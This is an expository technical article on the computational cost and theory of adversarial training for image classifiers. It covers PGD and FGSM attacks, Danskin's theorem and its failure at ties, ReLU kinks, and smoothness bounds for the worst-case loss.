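# When adversarial training costs no more than minimising a smooth objective

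## Adversarial training and what it means for two training problems to cost the same

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. It fits a model to the worst version of each training example that an adversary could produce within a fixed limit, whereas ordinary training uses the example as it stands. Researchers have known for more than a decade that accurate image classifiers can fail on images that look almost the same as the originals, and adversarial training addresses this weakness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits. It classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack had changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a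 scale from 0 to 1. An adversarially trained network kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training when it has to solve an inner optimisation problem, at least roughly, to find the worst version of every example at every step. Under certain conditions, however, this inner problem can be absorbed into a single smooth objective that ordinary gradient methods can minimise. Adversarial training then costs "the same" as ordinary training, though how much that claim is worth depends on what one counts as cost.

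### From an average of losses to an average of maxima

Ordinary training starts from n examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and a model with adjustable parameters θ. A loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model does on one example. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

F(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The gradient ∇F(θ) is the vector of partial derivatives and points in the direction F rises fastest. Gradient descent therefore moves the other way, repeating θ ← θ − η∇F(θ) with a step size η. Computing the gradient exactly requires a pass over all n examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it from a small random batch, and the estimate is correct on average but has some variance σ².

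Adversarial training replaces each loss by a maximum:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ φᵢ(θ), where φᵢ(θ) = max { ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the radius within which the adversary may move the input. The inner maximisation finds the δ that maximises the loss at fixed θ, and its value φᵢ(θ) is the worst-case loss. The outer minimisation chooses θ. This version is the constrained problem because the radius is a hard limit. Mądry and colleagues state it for the whole data distribution and trace such formulations back to Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of the 1930s and 1940s. Zhao (2026) gives the finite-sample form above as the working objective in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

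### The perturbation set and the search inside it

The norm ‖δ‖ determines which changes count as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ₂ norm is Euclidean length. The same ε can describe very different adversaries under the two norms. On a 784-pixel digit, for example, an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains perturbations with ℓ₂ length up to 28ε.

Every norm has a dual norm, ‖g‖* = max { ⟨g, δ⟩ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about ⟨g, δ⟩, so the largest first-order rise within radius ε is ε‖g‖*. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, and the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ₁, the sum of absolute values. If g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, an ℓ₂ adversary can raise the loss by about 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, while an ℓ∞ adversary can raise it by about 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, using δ = (0.1, −0.1). This δ equals ε·sign(g), the perturbation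 used by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is the one-step attack behind the 6.4% above.

Losses of neural networks are not linear in the input, so one step may miss the maximum. The usual remedy is projected gradient ascent, which the literature calls PGD because it is projected gradient descent on the negative loss. It repeats

δ ← Π( δ + α·sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ; x + δ, y)) )

where α is a step size and Π moves δ back to the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ ball, Π simply clips every coordinate to the range from −ε to ε. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. After the search, the parameters take an ordinary gradient step at the perturbed input, a shortcut that Danskin's theorem justifies under conditions on the loss.

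PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart, but their loss values were tightly clustered. This is decent evidence that the search was good enough on those networks, but they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out an isolated, higher maximum.

Each inner step takes a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) counts one pair of passes per batch for ordinary training, two for FGSM training and eleven for training with ten PGD steps. Measured slowdowns are smaller than these counts suggest. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) timed a small MNIST network and found that one epoch, a full pass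 over the training set, took about 5.4 + 2.65K seconds with K inner steps. An epoch with 40 steps therefore took about 20 times as long as an ordinary one, compared with the 41 times expected from counting passes. On the larger ResNet-50, *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch and 123.85 with 20 steps, a factor of 6.4. One reason for the gap is that an inner step needs no gradients for the weights. The backward pass can also stop early if the perturbation enters at an internal layer, a saving that *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) includes in its compute estimates for language models.

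### Smoothness, concavity and stationarity

A function f is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved: ‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖. For example, 3u² has derivative 6u and is 6-smooth, but |u| is not L-smooth for any L, because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Since |u| is the larger of u and −u, which are both smooth, taking a maximum can destroy smoothness. Adversarial training takes a maximum for every training example.

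A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, as with u². It is concave if the reverse holds. It is strongly concave, with constant μ > 0, if it curves downward by at least μ everywhere:

f(v) ≤ f(u) + ⟨∇f(u), v − u⟩ − (μ/2)‖v − u‖²

The function −2u² is strongly concave with μ = 4. The function −u⁴ has a single peak but is not strongly concave, because its curvature is zero at the peak. Strong concavity makes the maximiser unique and gradient ascent fast. The number of ascent steps needed to shrink the remaining gap by a fixed factor grows with the condition number κ = L/μ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. A neural network's loss is usually not concave in the perturbation. One way to make the adversary's objective concave is to use the penalised problem, which subtracts a penalty for the size of the perturbation instead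 of imposing a hard limit on it.

A point θ is an approximate stationary point of F if ‖∇F(θ)‖ ≤ τ for some small tolerance τ. For F(θ) = θ², every θ within τ/2 of zero qualifies. Optimisation papers usually write ε for this tolerance, but here, as in robustness papers, ε is the perturbation radius. It describes how strong the adversary is and is unrelated to τ, which describes how carefully one has trained.

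Stationarity is a weaker goal than minimisation, since the function θ³ is stationary at zero but has no minimum there. Theorists settle for it because global minimisation is intractable in general, as a lower bound in the textbook notes of Chewi (2026), *Lectures on Optimization*, shows. Suppose we know only that a function on the unit cube changes in value by no more than the largest change in any coordinate. With ten parameters, a deterministic method that works by evaluating the function may then need ten billion evaluations to come within 0.05 of the minimum.

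### What ordinary training costs

For an L-smooth function, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers the value by at least ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2L). While the gradient norm is above τ, each step therefore gains more than τ²/(2L). The total gain cannot exceed Δ, the gap between the starting value and the lowest value that F can approach. So gradient descent reaches an approximate stationary point within

2LΔ/τ² steps.

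*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no method improves on this by more than a constant factor across all L-smooth functions, even if it is randomised and uses higher derivatives. The hard functions in the proof need more dimensions as τ shrinks, so the bound describes the worst case, and a particular network may train faster.

Reaching this goal takes more gradients when they are noisy. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, analysed stochastic gradient methods for it, and the resulting benchmark is on the order of LΔσ²/τ⁴ stochastic gradients when τ is below σ. Detecting a gradient of size τ through noise of size σ takes about σ²/τ² samples, and doing so at each of about LΔ/τ² steps gives the τ⁴. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex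 Stochastic Optimization*, showed that this rate is the best possible. It improves to 1/τ³ only under the stronger assumption that the noisy gradients themselves vary smoothly on average, and with methods that can evaluate the same random sample at two points. Halving the tolerance thus multiplies the benchmark by 4 with exact gradients and by 16 with stochastic ones.

All of these results count calls to an oracle, a subroutine such as "return the gradient at this point". As Chewi points out, such counts ignore any computation between calls. They also ignore the computation inside a call, which is where adversarial training does most of its computation. If one call returns the gradient of the worst-case loss, the entire inner search takes place inside the oracle, and adversarial training needs no more calls than any other problem with the same L, Δ and σ. If one call instead returns a plain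 gradient of ℓ, the count includes the inner search.

### Reductions, and three meanings of equal cost

A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that builds one or more instances of B from an instance of A, runs a solver for B on them, and turns the results into a solution of A. A complete statement of the reduction includes its overhead, which is the number of solver calls, the accuracy each call needs, and the work done outside those calls.

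The standard example comes from convex optimisation. Some solvers work only on strongly convex functions. To use one on a convex function F that is not strongly convex, one can add a small term (s/2)‖x − x₀‖², where x₀ is the starting point and s is proportional to the error allowed. Allen-Zhu and Hazan (2016), in *Optimal Black-Box Reductions Between Optimization Objectives*, note that this classical trick adds a logarithmic factor to the running time and converges to the minimum of the altered function, not of F. They fix both defects by calling the solver repeatedly and halving s each time. With an accelerated solver, whose running time grows like 1/√s, each call takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so all the calls together take less than 3.5 times as long as the last. The total overhead is therefore a constant factor, even though higher accuracy requires more calls.

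*The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* (2021) adds the reverse reduction and argues that going from the convex setting to the strongly convex one and back generally loses only a constant factor, which is a strong form of equivalence. In our case, reducing ordinary training to adversarial training is trivial, because ordinary training is adversarial training with ε = 0. Reducing adversarial training to ordinary training requires conditions.

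The claim that adversarial and ordinary training cost the same can mean that both costs grow at the same rate as τ shrinks, that the constant factors in front of that rate also match, or that both take the same time on the same machine. Invented numbers show how much these meanings differ.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness L | 10 | 20 |
| Initial gap Δ | 1 | 1 |
| Steps allowed by 2LΔ/τ², for τ = 0.1 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
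| Gradient evaluations per step | 1 | 5 |
| Total evaluations, τ = 0.1 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Total evaluations, τ = 0.01 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

Both columns grow as 1/τ², so the problems are equivalent in the first sense. But adversarial training takes ten times as long at any tolerance if every evaluation takes equally long, because the worst-case loss is half as smooth and each step includes four inner ascent steps. The problems would not be quite equivalent even in the first sense if the number of inner steps had to grow with log(1/τ), a factor that theoretical papers often hide in their notation.

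Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) published a case that comes close to these figures. In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, they wrote that moderate robustness is achievable "at essentially no computational or statistical cost for smooth losses", and also reported that their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. These statements are consistent because their theorem concerns cost in the first sense, while running time is cost in the third. Apart from a term for inexact inner maximisation, the theorem bounds the average squared gradient norm after T steps by a multiple of 1/√T, which is equivalent to the 1/τ⁴ rate.

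### A cheap objective can be the wrong one

Two training procedures can also cost the same without solving the same problem. Sinha and colleagues minimise the penalised objective as a surrogate, and state that they give up prescribing the amount of robustness in advance. Anyone who needs protection at a particular radius has to establish separately how much the surrogate provides at that radius.

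It is useful to check whether a surrogate bounds the worst-case loss from above or below. If the surrogate is never smaller than the worst-case loss, a low surrogate value guarantees a low worst-case loss. Training on an attack uses a lower bound instead. The attack finds only one of the perturbations over which the maximum is taken, so its loss can never exceed the worst-case loss and may be far below it. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained with FGSM, which took two pairs of passes per batch, classified 69.65% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.01% under ten-step PGD. Training with ten-step PGD, which took eleven pairs, gave 54.38% and 50.60% respectively.

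Low compute alone does not cause the failure. FGSM started from a random point requires the same two pairs of passes and reached 47.16% accuracy under PGD on that network, though only 0.06% on a wider one. SORA, which adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss, also needs two pairs and reached 48.64% and 49.46% on the two networks.

A surrogate may also approximate adversarial training well only up to a certain radius. Johnson and Rim replace the inner search with a penalty on the network's response along a few directions computed from its weights and activations. An epoch takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. On MNIST, with perturbations measured as a fraction of the image's ℓ₂ length, their network matches 40-step adversarial training up to a radius of 0.012. At 0.15, it classifies 60.33% of images correctly, compared with 76.03% for the adversarially trained network.

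## When the worst-case loss has a gradient

The claim that an ordinary gradient step at the perturbed input lowers the worst-case loss needs justification, because the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. The usual justification is a theorem that J. M. Danskin published in the 1960s, in work on weapons allocation.

For a single training example, ℓ(θ, δ) is shorthand for ℓ(θ; x + δ, y). The theorem has two main hypotheses. First, the set of allowed perturbations must be compact, which for a set of vectors means closed and bounded. Every norm ball of radius ε is compact, and so is any finite list of perturbations. Second, the loss must be continuous, and its gradient ∇θℓ(θ, δ) must exist everywhere and vary continuously with θ and δ together. The loss need not be concave in δ or convex in θ, which makes the theorem attractive to people who train neural networks.

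Under these hypotheses, the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max ℓ(θ, δ) has a one-sided derivative in every direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max { ⟨h, ∇θℓ(θ, δ*)⟩ : δ* is a maximiser at θ }

This is the rate at which φ changes as the parameters start to move from θ in the direction h. The rate in the direction −h need not be the negative of this one. For example, |u| increases at rate 1 from zero in both directions.

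### Why the movement of the worst input drops out

If there is only one maximiser δ*, the maximum in Danskin's formula has a single term, ⟨h, ∇θℓ(θ, δ*)⟩. This is linear in h, so φ has an ordinary gradient:

∇φ(θ) = ∇θℓ(θ, δ*)

One can therefore differentiate the loss at the worst input and ignore how that input moves with the parameters.

To see why, let the parameters move from θ to θ + th, and let δₜ be a maximiser at the new point. The adversary could still use the old perturbation there, so φ rises by at least ℓ(θ + th, δ*) − ℓ(θ, δ*). It could also have used the new perturbation at the old point, so φ rises by at most ℓ(θ + th, δₜ) − ℓ(θ, δₜ). As t shrinks to zero, δₜ approaches δ* because the set of perturbations is compact and δ* is the unique maximiser at θ. Since the gradient is continuous, both bounds divided by t then approach the same slope.

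If the loss is ℓ(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2 with |δ| ≤ 1, then for θ between −1 and 1 the maximiser is δ* = θ and the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ²/2. Differentiating ℓ in θ with δ held fixed gives δ, which at the maximiser equals θ, the slope of φ. The maximiser moves with θ, but ℓ is flat in δ at its peak, so the movement contributes nothing to the slope. When θ exceeds 1, the maximiser stays at δ* = 1 and φ(θ) = θ − 1/2, whose slope is again δ*. The movement does affect the second derivative of φ, which is 1 for θ between −1 and 1 even though ℓ is linear in θ at any fixed δ. Danskin's hypotheses are therefore not enough to bound how fast the gradient changes.

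The worst-case loss φ has a gradient if the maximiser is unique, but it can also have one when there are several. If a network ignores one pixel, every allowed value of that pixel gives another maximiser with the same gradient. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) extends a result of Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal to many parameters. Wherever φ and the loss at a maximiser are both differentiable, their gradients agree. The difficulty arises only where φ has no gradient.

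### A corollary that fails at ties

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from Danskin's theorem. According to their corollary, stepping against the gradient at any maximiser δ̄ lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. One successful search per example would then always be enough.

The proof sets h = ∇θℓ(θ, δ̄). The maximum in Danskin's formula is at least as large as the term for δ̄, which is ‖h‖², so φ rises along h. If φ were differentiable, it would therefore fall along −h. But Danskin's formula gives one-sided derivatives, and along −h it shows only that φ′(θ; −h) ≥ −‖h‖². This limits how fast φ can fall but doesn't show that it falls.

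The argument does work for a minimum over perturbations, as in *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019). Danskin's formula then contains a minimum over all minimisers, so the term for any one of them bounds the derivative from above by −‖h‖².

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary and shows that the step can raise the worst-case loss whatever the learning rate. Volkan Cevher, a co-author, gives a very small counterexample in his lecture slides (Cevher (2023), *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*). The loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ maximises the loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives the gradient 1, and a step of any length t against it raises the worst-case loss from 0 to t.

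In that case θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no direction could have reduced the worst-case loss. An example where the loss can still be reduced needs two parameters. Suppose the adversary has two perturbations, which produce the losses θ₁ and θ₂ − θ₁. Both losses are zero at the origin, where their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

| Step from the origin | θ₁ | θ₂ − θ₁ | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
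| −t(1, 0) | −t | t | t |
| −t(−1, 1) | t | −2t | t |
| −t(0.2, 0.4) | −0.2t | −0.2t | −0.2t |

Stepping against either gradient lowers one loss and raises the other, however small t is. The last step lowers both losses by moving against 0.6(1, 0) + 0.4(−1, 1), the shortest weighted average of the two gradients.

### Using several maximisers at once

In general, a direction lowers φ to first order if it has a negative inner product with the gradient at every maximiser. The steepest such direction is opposite to the shortest weighted average of those gradients. If that average is zero, no direction lowers φ to first order.

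Latorre and colleagues based a training method on this reading of the theorem and called it Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which discusses DDi for text classifiers, explains that there may be infinitely many maximisers, so the method uses a finite set of M adversarial examples for each input and looks for the best weighted average of their gradients. The extra examples add a lot of computation if each needs its own search. With ten-step PGD, ten separate searches would raise the count from eleven pairs of passes per batch to 110, not including the computation needed to find the weights.

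DDi found better directions than PGD on a synthetic problem. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues compared the methods on networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance over the batch. With DDi, robustness rose faster early in training, and training was more stable. They acknowledged that PGD training still did better on networks with batch normalisation and ReLU units, which output max(0, z), and that current theory could not explain why. Both components are very common in image classifiers. Batch normalisation also makes the loss on one image depend on the others in its batch, so the objective no longer splits into a separate maximum for each example.

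Cevher remarks in the slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The two-parameter example suggests one reason. Suppose training starts at the origin and each step moves η against the gradient of the larger loss, beginning with the loss θ₁. The worst-case loss goes from 0 to η, then to 0, 0, 0 and −η. The first step raises the loss, but after five steps the parameters reach (−η, −2η), the same point that five steps of −η(0.2, 0.4) would reach. Three steps against one gradient and two against the other average out to the right direction, and each step needs one gradient instead of two.

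This behaviour has a firm theoretical basis when the loss is convex in the parameters. The worst-case loss is then convex too, and the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, meaning the slope of a plane that touches φ at θ and never rises above it. A sufficiently short step against a nonzero subgradient brings the parameters closer to every minimiser, even if it raises φ. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) uses this property to train groups of communicating agents. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also uses it, for a Gaussian model. The loss of that model is not convex in the mean and covariance, so the paper first changes variables to make the theorem apply. No such change of variables is available for neural networks, so the averaging argument is only suggestive for them.

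### Are ties rare?

A defender of the corollary could reply, with some justification, that exact ties hardly ever occur. Danskin's hypotheses make φ locally Lipschitz, so it has a gradient at almost every θ, and at those points the loss gradient at any maximiser equals the gradient of φ. A network with random initial parameters has probability zero of starting at a tie where the maximisers give different gradients.

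But minimisation moves the parameters towards ties. In the |θ| example, training from any starting point leads to zero, the only tie. More generally, reducing the largest of several losses tends to bring it level with the next largest.

A near-tie can also make a gradient step raise the worst-case loss, because training steps have a finite length. In the two-parameter example, suppose θ₁ exceeds θ₂ − θ₁ by 0.01. The maximiser is unique and the gradient is (1, 0), but any step −t(1, 0) with t above 0.01 raises the worst-case loss.

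Measurements on real networks show that near-ties are common. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher compared perturbations found from different starting points on the same image. The perturbations stayed far apart, but their losses clustered around a value far above the loss on the clean image. Mądry and colleagues had found much the same, with angles of about 90° between perturbations and a lower loss at points between them. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) add in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that, depending on the loss, there can be infinitely many global maximisers when ε is much larger than the smallest perturbation that changes the classification.

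These measurements don't show how the parameter gradients compare. At a tie, the corollary fails only if the gradient at some other maximiser makes an angle of 90° or more with the gradient at the chosen one. Two perturbed copies of the same image, with the same label, may well have gradients less than 90° apart. So the corollary is false, but it is hard to say how often its failure affects a real training run.

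Ties matter more for guarantees about the number of training steps. The gradient of |θ| has size 1 everywhere except at zero, so it doesn't shrink as θ approaches the minimum, and with a fixed step size θ ends up jumping back and forth. The bound of 2LΔ/τ² steps for ordinary training requires a finite L, and no finite L exists when the gradient jumps.

### When the search finds only an approximate maximiser

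Danskin's formula uses exact maximisers, which PGD is not guaranteed to find. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply to adversarial training, though in practice the trained networks resist the type of perturbation used in training.

Mądry and colleagues tried to repair the argument by shrinking the perturbation set. A local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region around it, so the theorem applies to that region. A short step against the gradient lowers the loss at the perturbation PGD found, but the guarantee covers only an adversary confined to that region, and the next search may end up in a different one.

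Liang and colleagues give an example in which a poor search for the worst perturbation stalls training completely. The loss is max(θδ, 0)² with δ between −1 and 1, which corresponds to a one-layer ReLU network with a single data point. At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its derivative with respect to θ is 2. But the loss is flat in δ at δ = 0, so a gradient search can stop there, where the derivative with respect to θ is zero. The loss is also flat for every negative δ, so a search from a uniformly random starting point gets stuck half the time.

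A search can also come very close to the maximum and still return a badly wrong gradient. In the two-parameter example at θ = (0, −0.001), the losses are 0 and −0.001. A search that returns the second perturbation misses the maximum by only 0.001 but gives the gradient (−1, 1) instead of (1, 0), and stepping against (−1, 1) raises the worst-case loss. The tightly clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues observed are therefore evidence that PGD finds nearly the right loss, but weaker evidence that it finds nearly the right gradient. If the loss were strongly concave in δ, finding nearly the right loss would also mean finding nearly the right gradient, because any perturbation with a nearly maximal loss would be close to the unique maximiser.

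Searches also tend to stop early. Liang and colleagues ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness, on 88 CIFAR-10 images for up to 500 iterations. The attacks often found their best values after the package's default iteration limit, and the number of iterations they needed varied by image. Searches during training are usually much shorter.

### ReLU units and kinks in the loss

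ReLU units violate the theorem's other hypothesis, that the loss is continuously differentiable in the parameters, because max(0, z) has a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that the kinks have measure zero, so training will never land on one. That is reasonable for ordinary training, where the inputs do not depend on the parameters. But an adversary chooses the input after seeing the parameters, and the worst input may lie exactly on a kink.

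Two ReLU units can produce the loss −|δ − θ|, where the adversary chooses δ between −1 and 1. For every θ in that range, the loss is greatest at its kink, δ = θ. The worst-case loss is therefore zero, and so is its slope in θ, but a search that ends slightly to one side of the kink returns a slope of 1 or −1. Something similar can happen in a two-class ReLU network with the usual logistic loss. The adversary is maximising a piecewise linear function of the input, so the maximiser generally lies on a kink unless every pixel is at its limit.

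Liang and colleagues use a version of Danskin's theorem that allows kinks by replacing the gradient with the Clarke subdifferential. At a kink, this set contains the gradients from each side and all their weighted averages. For |u| at zero, it is the interval from −1 to 1. Under certain conditions, the subdifferential of φ consists of the weighted averages of the subdifferentials at all the maximisers, so one exact maximiser is again enough to find an element of it. One of the conditions is Clarke regularity, which |u| satisfies but −|u| does not. The loss −|δ − θ| violates it, and the formula would give the whole interval from −1 to 1 when the correct answer is zero. Ordinary networks can violate the condition too, because a ReLU unit with a negative output weight has the same kind of kink.

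Smooth activation functions avoid the problem, and Latorre and colleagues used them in the experiments where DDi did well. For ReLU networks, the evidence for the usual gradient step is mainly experimental. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily. They generated those examples with PGD, so the measured loss is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

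## When that gradient changes smoothly

The bound of 2LΔ/τ² steps applies to the worst-case loss only if that loss is L-smooth. Its gradient is the loss gradient at the worst input, so changing the parameters can change it both directly and by moving the worst input. A smooth loss limits the direct effect. The standard argument assumes that the inner objective is strongly concave to limit how far the worst input moves.

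Let f(θ, z) be the inner objective, where z is the perturbed input, which the adversary chooses from a closed convex set. Three constants bound how fast the gradients of f change.

| Constant | Gradient that changes | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| L_θθ | ∇θf, the gradient used for training | the parameters, with the input fixed |
| L_θz | ∇θf | the input, with the parameters fixed |
| L_zθ | ∇zf, the gradient used by the adversary | the parameters, with the input fixed |

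L_θθ is the smoothness constant of ordinary training on a fixed input. The other two constants are equal if f is twice continuously differentiable and distances are Euclidean, because both measure the same matrix of mixed second derivatives.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if f is also λ-strongly concave in z, the maximiser moves by at most L_zθ/λ per unit of parameter change, and the worst-case loss φ is smooth with constant

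L_θθ + L_θz·L_zθ/λ.

### How far the worst input can move

Let z₁ and z₂ be the maximisers at θ₁ and θ₂. At θ₂, strong concavity makes f fall at least quadratically as z moves away from the maximiser z₂:

f(θ₂, z₁) ≤ f(θ₂, z₂) − (λ/2)‖z₂ − z₁‖²

Applying the definition of strong concavity at z₁ gives a second inequality:

f(θ₂, z₂) ≤ f(θ₂, z₁) + ⟨∇zf(θ₂, z₁), z₂ − z₁⟩ − (λ/2)‖z₂ − z₁‖²

When we add the two, the values of f cancel:

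λ‖z₂ − z₁‖² ≤ ⟨∇zf(θ₂, z₁), z₂ − z₁⟩

At θ₁ the maximiser is z₁, so f cannot initially rise along the line from z₁ to z₂. This means that ⟨∇zf(θ₁, z₁), z₂ − z₁⟩ ≤ 0, and subtracting this quantity from the right-hand side can only make that side larger:

λ‖z₂ − z₁‖² ≤ ⟨∇zf(θ₂, z₁) − ∇zf(θ₁, z₁), z₂ − z₁⟩ ≤ L_zθ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖·‖z₂ − z₁‖

Dividing by λ‖z₂ − z₁‖ gives the bound on the maximiser's movement.

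Strong concavity also makes the maximiser unique, so ∇φ(θ) equals ∇θf at the maximiser. Changing θ₁ to θ₂ with the input held at z₁ changes this gradient by at most L_θθ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖. Moving the input from z₁ to z₂ then changes the gradient by at most L_θz‖z₂ − z₁‖, which is no more than (L_θz·L_zθ/λ)‖θ₂ − θ₁‖. Adding the coefficients of ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ in these two bounds gives the smoothness constant above.

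The proof needs a convex set because every point on the line from z₁ to z₂ must be an allowed input. For example, if f(θ, z) = θz − z²/2 and the adversary may choose only z = 1 or z = −1, the worst-case loss is |θ| − 1/2, which has a kink at θ = 0 even though the formula for f is strongly concave in z. The set can be unbounded, because the bound on movement keeps the maximiser within a ball while θ stays near θ₁, and Danskin's theorem applies to that ball.

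If L is at least as large as all three constants, the worst-case loss has smoothness constant at most L(1 + κ), where κ = L/λ. The bound for ordinary training then allows at most 1 + κ times as many steps, for the same Δ and τ. With κ = 10, that is at most 11 times as many outer steps, not counting the inner steps.

### From a parabola to a kink

No smaller constant would work in general. For f(θ, z) = θz − (λ/2)z² with z unrestricted, L_θθ is 0 and the other two constants are 1. The maximiser z = θ/λ moves by exactly 1/λ per unit of θ, and the worst-case loss θ²/(2λ) has second derivative 1/λ, which equals the bound. If we replace θz by bθz and add (a/2)θ² to f, with a > 0, the second derivative becomes a + b²/λ, which also equals the bound.

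For a twice differentiable f with an unrestricted maximiser, the second derivative of φ in one dimension is f_θθ + f_θz²/|f_zz|. The second term comes from the adversary's movement and cannot be negative, so it can only add upward curvature. If f_θθ is negative, the two terms partly cancel and φ can be smoother than the bound implies.

Restricting z to [−1, 1] gives the example from the discussion of Danskin's theorem, now with a general λ. The worst-case loss is the Huber function, which statisticians use to make estimates less sensitive to outliers:

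φ(θ) = θ²/(2λ) if |θ| ≤ λ, and |θ| − λ/2 otherwise.

Its slope is continuous and changes at a rate of 1/λ in the middle and 0 outside. As λ goes to zero, the parabola narrows and the function approaches |θ|, differing from it by at most λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.05 and the smoothness constant is 10. With λ = 0.01, they are 0.005 and 100. At λ = 0, the worst input jumps from −1 to 1 as θ passes zero, which produces the kink.

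### Is the loss strongly concave in the input?

The simplest way to use the lemma is to assume that the training loss is strongly concave in the input. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (Xiao, Qin and colleagues, 2022) assumes this locally and derives the same constant for adversaries limited by the ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ norms. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis that also needs strong concavity, and states that this assumption does not hold in practice.

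The assumption fails even for logistic regression. The loss of a linear classifier with weights w and label y = ±1 is log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)). As a function of x, it curves upward along w and is flat in every direction perpendicular to w, so it is convex. When the loss is convex, the worst input lies at the edge of the allowed set, as Sabelli (2026) notes in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* for models that depend on the input through a single inner product. The squared loss of linear regression is also convex in the input, and Xiao, Qin and colleagues use it as their opening example. They find that its worst-case version has kinks, which their later lemma would rule out if the lemma's assumption held.

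Neural networks need not be convex in the input, but there is a limit on how concave a non-negative loss can be. Suppose the loss is λ-strongly concave on a ball of radius ε. Wherever the maximiser lies, the ball contains another point at least ε away from it, where the loss is lower by at least λε²/2. Since the loss at that point cannot be negative, the worst-case loss φ(θ) is at least λε²/2, so λ ≤ 2φ(θ)/ε². Successful training makes φ small, so λ must also be small, and the smoothness bound grows unless the mixed constants shrink too. For example, if ε = 0.3 and the worst-case loss is 0.009, λ can be at most 0.2.

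Allowing several norms at once causes a separate problem. Xiao, Qin and colleagues' lemma also covers an adversary who chooses the worst input from the union of three balls, but that union is generally not convex. Take f(θ, z) = ⟨θ, z⟩ − 0.05‖z‖² in two dimensions, where ‖·‖ is the Euclidean norm, and let the adversary choose z from an ℓ₁ ball of radius 1.5 or an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. At θ = (2.025, 1), the inputs (1.5, 0) and (1, 1) both maximise f, with value 2.925. The gradient of the worst-case loss therefore jumps between these two vectors at that θ, even though f is strongly concave in z. Adding a Euclidean ball of radius 1 does not change this, because it lies inside the ℓ∞ ball.

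Subtracting a large enough penalty on the perturbation can make the objective concave in the perturbation, but that changes the problem. We need another bound for the constrained problem with the original loss.

### The leftover term

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, dropped strong concavity and kept only the smoothness assumptions. Their proof compares gradients in the same two stages. Without strong concavity, all they can say about the worst inputs at θ₁ and θ₂ is that both lie in the same ball and are at most 2ε apart. This gives

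‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL_θz.

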